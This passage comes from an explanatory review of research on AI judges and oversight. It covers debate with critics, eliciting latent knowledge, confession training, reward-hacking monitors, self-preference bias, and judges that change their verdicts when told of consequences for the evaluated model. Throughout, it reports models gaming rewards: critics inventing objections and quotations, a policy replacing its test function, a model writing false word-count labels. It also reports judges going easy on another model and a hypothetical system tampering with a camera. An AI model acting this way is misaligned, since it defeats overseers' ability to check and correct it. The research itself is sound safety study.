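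Kenton and colleagues describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026) that also trained a solver and a critic against a weaker judge, but on easier mathematics problems. The critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, but the solver's accuracy still rose. This is possible because, when training compares several answers to the same problem, right answers can still score higher than wrong ones even if the critic lowers all the scores. The starting policy could already solve most of these problems, so the solver had less to learn than in the DeepMind experiment. Kenton and colleagues suspect that this is why Wells and colleagues limited the policy's reasoning.

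Another DeepMind test looked at what limits an honest critic. The researchers kept the solver fixed and used the answer key to reward the critic for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The critic improved only slowly. When they rewarded it just for classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so reasonably well, so a lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too reluctant to change its mind, and a strong critic cannot make up for a judge that doesn't respond to good arguments.

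### When a critic's objections help

Elasky and colleagues measured when judges do respond, without training any models. A strong model solved a problem, another copy of it agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged the result. For comparison, the solver defended its own answer without a critic. The problems came from programming contests and from ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from pairs of coloured grids.

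The table shows the share of problems that each model solved alone and the critic's effect on the judge's macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers. The last two columns show how often the judge had done its own checking when it reached the correct verdict.

| Critic / judge | Task | Critic solves | Judge solves | Gain from critic | Judge checks, no critic | Judge checks, with critic |
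|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B / Qwen3.5 35B | Programming | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss 120B / gpt-oss 20B | Programming | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | Programming | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

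Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped when it was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated its objection as a claim to check. The gpt-oss judge usually just summarized what the critic had said. The gap in solving skill doesn't explain when the critic helped. The first and fourth pairs have almost the same gap, 8.5 and 8.7 points, but the critic helped only the first. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points.

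In the three successful pairs, the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Rounds of argument after the first objection made no measurable difference.

Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and in this set the two conditions always held or failed together. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky and colleagues, 2026, rewritten in June) describes the dividing line as a threshold in the judge's capability, much as Irving and colleagues had expected. That threshold can't be the same solving rate for every task, since Gemini 3 Flash benefited while solving only one puzzle in eight.

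### Whether the critic has to be trained

If a critic's first objection does most of the work, a developer might save money by prompting a fixed critic instead of training one. Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026). They used best-of-n selection as a cheap stand-in for training. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each. If J(a, c) is the judge's score for solution a after critique c, an ideal solver picks the solution with the highest

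min J(a, c),

where the minimum is over all the critiques. This is the solution that best survives its strongest criticism. By drawing fewer solutions or critiques from the pool, the researchers could vary how hard each player optimized.

On a set of programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the score but made the solutions worse. Adding an ordinary critic reversed the decline in quality. Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques instead of a random one did not measurably change the solver's accuracy. A rebuttal from the solver helped on programming and grid puzzles but hurt on formal proofs, where letting the solver reason at greater length helped more than debate.

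Kenton and colleagues concluded instead that the critic must train alongside the solver, after preliminary runs in which debate with a fixed critic did no better than having no critic. The amount of optimization pressure may explain the disagreement. Over many training steps, a solver can learn what a fixed critic misses, just as it learns what a fixed judge misses. Picking the best of 20 solutions to a single problem gives it no chance to learn this. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this limit. Its main results also cover only 28 problems, so a small benefit from a stronger critic could have gone unnoticed.

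### Older models as judges, and tasks without an answer key

The DeepMind experiment imitates a likely way of building AI systems, in which a developer uses its current model to reward the next one during training. The judge then falls behind as the new model improves. Debate is meant to compensate by giving the judge a critic that improves as fast as the solver.

The post goes further and suggests that strong optimization will find flaws in "any fixed provider of reward, no matter how intelligent", unless something in the training prevents it. If so, replacing the older judge with one as capable as the new model would only delay exploitation. In every set-up the team tried, a solver trained without an opponent learned to exploit the judge. But the judges were all relatively weak, so these experiments provide little evidence about very intelligent ones.

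Flash and Flash Lite also have similar designs and training data, so a judge overseeing a very different or far more capable system might fail in other ways. Debate assumes that both players are trying to win. Two copies of an already misaligned model could cooperate to fool the judge, so the team plans to begin debate training before a model becomes misaligned.

Kenton and colleagues think the most important question is whether debate works on tasks without checkable answers, which are the tasks that need it most. In mathematics, a judge can test an objection by redoing the calculation. On a question of taste or values, it may have no such test, and a persuasive or flattering argument may be much harder to tell from a sound one. A critic may also have no error to expose when reasonable people would prefer different answers.

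Mathematics was harder for the judge in one respect, because it had to decide whether the final answer was right, and a flawed solution can still reach the right answer. Even after the critic found a mistake, the judge might therefore have to solve the whole problem. A judge that rated the reasoning could stop at the first serious flaw.

Success on such tasks is also difficult to measure. The post suggests training with a small policy and judge and using a more powerful language model as the gold standard. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a gold standard of this kind accepted rules that the policy had invented. A critic would have had an incentive to point these out, but the gold standard might also have accepted rules invented by the critic.

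## Judges that could detect exploitation but may not report it

A judge can know enough to find a flaw without a critic pointing it out and still accept the answer. To prevent exploitation, a judge must be able to detect the flaw, its prompt must make it use that ability, and it must report what it finds. Greater capability provides only the ability to detect flaws, because the developer chooses the prompt and what the judge reports depends on what its training rewarded.

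Zhou's arithmetic judge, for example, accepted most of the trained policy's wrong answers until its prompt made it commit to its own answer first. A prompt can also leave out information that a judge needs, however capable it is. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a model revised 1,080 answers to requests whose requirements a program could check. With only an instruction to revise, it met 98 requirements that it had previously missed and broke 56 that it had previously met. Given reports from a judge that saw the answers but not the requests, it fixed 90 and broke 331. Reports from a judge that also saw the requests improved the answers.

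### Learning what the trainer would believe

Developers usually train a judge to match verdicts from people or another model. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) argued in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, an Alignment Research Center report, that such training may reward a model for reporting what its trainers would believe instead of what it knows.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI system that operates a vault's machinery to protect a diamond. The owner can't follow what the machinery does, so the system predicts what the vault's camera will show under each possible plan and chooses a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. That plan might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The owner could install more cameras, but a capable enough system might find a plan that fools all of them. But the system has to account for the tampering to predict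 the video correctly, so the owner would like to ask it whether the diamond is safe.

Christiano and colleagues add a *reporter*, a part of the network that answers questions using the calculations behind the prediction. People can train it only on cases simple enough for them to know the right answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those. The *direct translator* puts what the system has worked out into human terms. The *human simulator* answers with what a person would conclude from the video. The two disagree only when the video would mislead people, and the human simulator then reports that the diamond is safe.

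Mistakes in the training labels favour the human simulator. Suppose people label 10,000 cases and get ten wrong because the video misled them. The human simulator matches all 10,000 labels, but the direct translator disagrees with those ten, so the human simulator has the lower training error. Making the model more capable doesn't remove the problem, because it probably also makes the model better at predicting what people will believe.

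One proposed remedy is to reward reporters whose answers vary more. The human simulator's answers depend only on what people can observe, while honest answers should also change with events off camera. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a reporter that would earn this reward without being honest. It picks at random among the situations that would fit the video, using the system's internal state as the source of randomness. Its answers vary, but the owner learns nothing about the diamond from the variation.

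Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can think of any plausible case in which it fails, so their argument doesn't show how often training would produce a human simulator. Something similar may have happened to Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges, which learned to match gpt-oss-120b and gave high scores to the same deceptive refusals. But nobody has shown that those judges detected that the quoted rules were invented, and they may have made the same mistake as gpt-oss-120b.

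### Rewarding a model for admitting its faults

The policy itself may be best placed to detect whether it cheated. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train a policy to report this. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answered a request, a further message asked it for a *confession*. The confession lists every explicit and implicit instruction the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult choices.

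One prompt required a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model had trouble counting words exactly, so it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence whether or not the number was right. A careless judge might have trusted the labels. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness, accuracy and coverage of uncertainties, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. Suppose a model earns one point by cheating on its answer and another for an accurate confession, while a false confession passes the judge 40% of the time. Admitting the cheating earns two points, while hiding it earns an average of 1.4. If admitting it also removed the point for the answer, the model would earn only one point and would do better by hiding it. Developers therefore can't use the confessions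 to punish cheating during training without bringing back the reason to hide it.

Separating the rewards is not enough if false confessions score as well as true ones. OpenAI argues that they usually don't, because a truthful account backed by evidence is generally easier to produce than a consistent false one that passes the judge. This seems plausible for the letter, since a judge can count the words, but it is less clear for a fault that leaves no visible trace in the answer. A false report of compliance might then be just as easy to write, and a judge that couldn't check it would reward whatever seemed believable, much as in the vault example.

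OpenAI tested the trained model on several sets of requests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in 4.4% of all answers. The share of violations it failed to admit depends on how often it broke instructions. If half of the answers broke instructions, that share would be 8.8%, and if only a tenth did, it would be 44%.

Almost all of the missed violations occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realize it had made a mistake. A confession can reveal only faults the model recognizes, so it helps little when a judge and policy share a blind spot. The method also worked when the model wrote no reasoning before its answer, which suggests it doesn't depend on a readable record of the model's reasoning.

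OpenAI also tested whether a policy would exploit the reward for honesty. It trained the policy with a weaker model as the judge of both answers and confessions. The policy learned to exploit this judge with its answers, whose scores kept rising while a stronger evaluator found them less accurate. Its confessions became more accurate, and by the end of training it admitted nearly every violation, although the judge of the confessions was just as easy to fool.

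This is unusually good evidence that a weak judge can stay useful under training. Exposure, in Lyu and colleagues' sense, may explain why. Honest admissions may have been common and well rewarded from the start, so the model had little to gain from inventing excuses. With longer training, it could still learn to make false confessions that score better. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept, used relatively little computation and data, and was testing its own method.

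Even a perfect confession doesn't change the policy's behaviour or make the judge harder to exploit. In the weak-judge experiment, the policy kept exploiting the reward for its answers while admitting it more reliably. A developer who reads the confessions can still find the judge's flaw and repair it.

### Asking a separate judge to look for exploitation

Most judges only rate how good an answer is, but a developer can also ask a judge whether an answer exploits the reward. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested this with programming problems. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter model, could earn full reward by replacing the function that tested its program. The main judge was a 235-billion-parameter model from the same family. Its prompt described the task and explained reward hacking in general terms,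 but did not mention this loophole.

The judge scored each answer from 0 to 10 for signs of exploitation. Wong and colleagues set the cut-off so that the judge would wrongly flag 5% of honest answers in a validation set. They noted that the judges were difficult to calibrate without examples from the task itself. A 5% false-positive rate can still be a problem early in training. If ten answers in 1,000 exploit the loophole and the judge catches nine, it will also flag about 50 honest answers, so only about 15% of its flags will be correct.

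Wong and colleagues compared several judges' accuracy before training with their accuracy over the last 20 training steps, and found that more capable judges lost less. This supports the expectation that capability improves detection, and that some of the improvement remains as the policy changes. Reasoning before the verdict helped less reliably, raising the main judge's final accuracy but lowering that of GLM 5.1, another large open model.

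### Honest mistakes and favouritism

A judge may give a wrong verdict because it lacks knowledge or reasons badly. It may also be biased towards some answers for reasons other than their quality, and other judges may share that bias. Or it may recognize that an answer is bad and deliberately give a false verdict to bring about some result. These causes need different remedies, but they can look the same in a table of scores.

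A model that judges its own writing may recognize it and still favor it. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarize news articles and then compare the summaries. Each model tended to prefer its own. GPT-4 could also tell its own summaries from those of people and the other two models 73.5% of the time.

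To test whether recognition caused the preference, Panickssery and colleagues trained models to get better or worse at recognizing their own text. The better a model recognized its own text, the more it preferred its own summaries. Models trained on unrelated properties, such as the number of vowels, showed the same relationship between recognition and preference. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also switched their preference when the researchers swapped the labels showing who had written each summary. This is some evidence of favouritism, though the researchers acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference.

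A model's preference for its own text is harmless if that text really is better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this on problems with definite answers, using pairs in which one answer was right and the other wrong. When the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model preferred its own solution to a mathematics problem, that solution was right 97% of the time. But when its own solution was the wrong one, it still chose it 86% of the time. Stronger models generally made this mistake more often than weaker ones, though reasoning at length before the verdict reduced it.

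The 86% doesn't necessarily show favouritism. A model that found a wrong argument convincing when writing it will probably find it convincing again when judging it, and might have been equally convinced if another model had written it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues separated the two explanations in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026). They replaced the judge's own inferior answer with an inferior answer from another model and measured how often the judge chose the replacement. Only the difference between this rate and the rate for the judge's own answer counts as self-preference. With this control, about half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant.

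The table shows their results for Qwen2.5 judges on open-ended requests, where a panel of three other models decided which answer was better.

| Judge's size (parameters) | Judge chooses its own inferior answer | Difference from another model's inferior answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
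| 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest judges were close to guessing and did not favour their own text. The larger ones made fewer errors, but self-preference accounted for a larger share of them, reaching about half for the 32-billion-parameter judge. So a more capable judge may be more accurate overall but more biased toward its own text. These results come from one model family on one test, and the panel has biases of its own.

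Checking answers against specific criteria doesn't remove the bias either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measured self-preference with a ratio, where values above 1 indicate bias. On programming problems, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that judges recognized as their own. Familiar wording didn't fully explain the effect, because the ratio for programming was still 1.48 among the outputs that judges found most predictable, though it was only 1.03 for medical questions.

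### Mistakes that capable models share

A judge that is a different model from the one it scores can still favor models similar to itself. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges decide, without an answer key, whether other models had answered difficult questions correctly. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge marked 71% of the answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as correct, and 67% of those from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

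To measure how similar two models are, Goel and colleagues calculate

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In a simple version of κ, two models count as agreeing on a question when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also accounts for which wrong answers the models tend to give and how much probability they assign to each.

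Goel and colleagues controlled for models' accuracy and still found that judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. The remaining correlation between similarity and marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and tended to be weaker for larger judges. However, when they compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Greater capability may therefore weaken each judge's preference for similar models while making judges and policies more alike. The study is correlational and measures similarity only on multiple-choice questions.

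Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading judges from different developers had an average correlation of 0.42 with each other, but only 0.07 with those of small open models. Differences in question difficulty did not explain the 0.42 correlation. On a set of safety judgments, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority verdict was right only 68%.

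If mistakes in judging overlap with mistakes in answering in the same way, a judge as capable as its policy makes fewer errors overall but is more likely to miss the errors that the policy makes. A weaker or very different judge would make more errors, but fewer of them might coincide with the policy's.

Even judges with quite different designs can make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialized decision models, which are cheaper and faster. Their errors were correlated, even with each vendor's more expensive models. Language models also made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even with high reasoning effort. The study didn't establish whether the cause was shared training, unstated scoring conventions or disagreement among the human raters.

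Newer models are not clearly less biased judges either. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) made changes that should not affect a verdict and counted how many more verdicts changed than chance would produce. Across twelve tests, this excess averaged 14.0 verdicts per 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.7 for GPT-4o and 9.7 for the median of five judges from 2026. But some of the newer judges' verdicts moved against the answer with the added cue, in one test by 68 percentage points. A policy couldn't exploit such a judge by adding that cue, so the total number of changed verdicts overstates the risk of exploitation.

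### Verdicts with consequences for another model

If a judge gives false verdicts deliberately, its verdicts should depend on their consequences. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges change their verdicts when they know the consequences. Three open models judged the same 1,520 answers, mostly as safe or unsafe, under four sets of instructions. One set mentioned no consequences. In each of the others, the judge was also told either that low scores would get the evaluated model retrained, that low scores would get it permanently withdrawn, or that high scores would get it deployed to millions of people.

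Gupta and colleagues report that judges became more lenient under all three conditions, calling answers unsafe 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points less often on average. Their detailed results for one judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, show a smaller average drop of about one point. The largest change on the safety questions came when a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek judge was told that high scores would lead to deployment. It called 23.3% of subtly harmful answers unsafe, down from 33.1%.

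The DeepSeek judge wrote out its reasoning, and a keyword search of 4,560 examples found no mention of the consequences. A developer reading that reasoning could not have told why the verdicts had changed. The Qwen judge's leniency also made it more accurate on some clearly safe answers, which it stopped calling unsafe. In other cases the judges became stricter. On a test of general quality, DeepSeek-V3 marked down refusals 11 points more often after learning that low scores would lead to withdrawal.

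Gupta and colleagues had expected the prospect of deployment to make judges stricter. They suggest that training has given the models a general tendency to avoid conflict. A judge trying to help the evaluated model would also be lenient in all three conditions, because leniency would spare that model from retraining or withdrawal and help it reach deployment. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also had no condition with an equally dramatic but irrelevant sentence, so the judges may have been reacting to the presence of extra text rather than to its meaning.

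Honest errors and shared biases are therefore well documented, but none of these experiments shows that a judge deliberately gave a false verdict. The nearest case is the critic in Kenton and colleagues' debates, which learned to invent quotations when doing so won debates. However, the critic was rewarded for winning, while most judges in these experiments stayed fixed and gained nothing from a false verdict.

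To show that a judge deliberately gave a false verdict, researchers would need evidence that it identified the flaw in a particular answer and withheld it because of the verdict's consequences. They could give a judge the same answer three times, with real consequences for the verdict, irrelevant ones and none, and ask it about the flaw separately each time. They could also train judges to confess by separately rewarding an honest account of each verdict. OpenAI's results suggest that this might reveal faults that a judge recognizes. A judge probably wouldn't report a preference for text like its own if it didn't recognize that preference as a bias.
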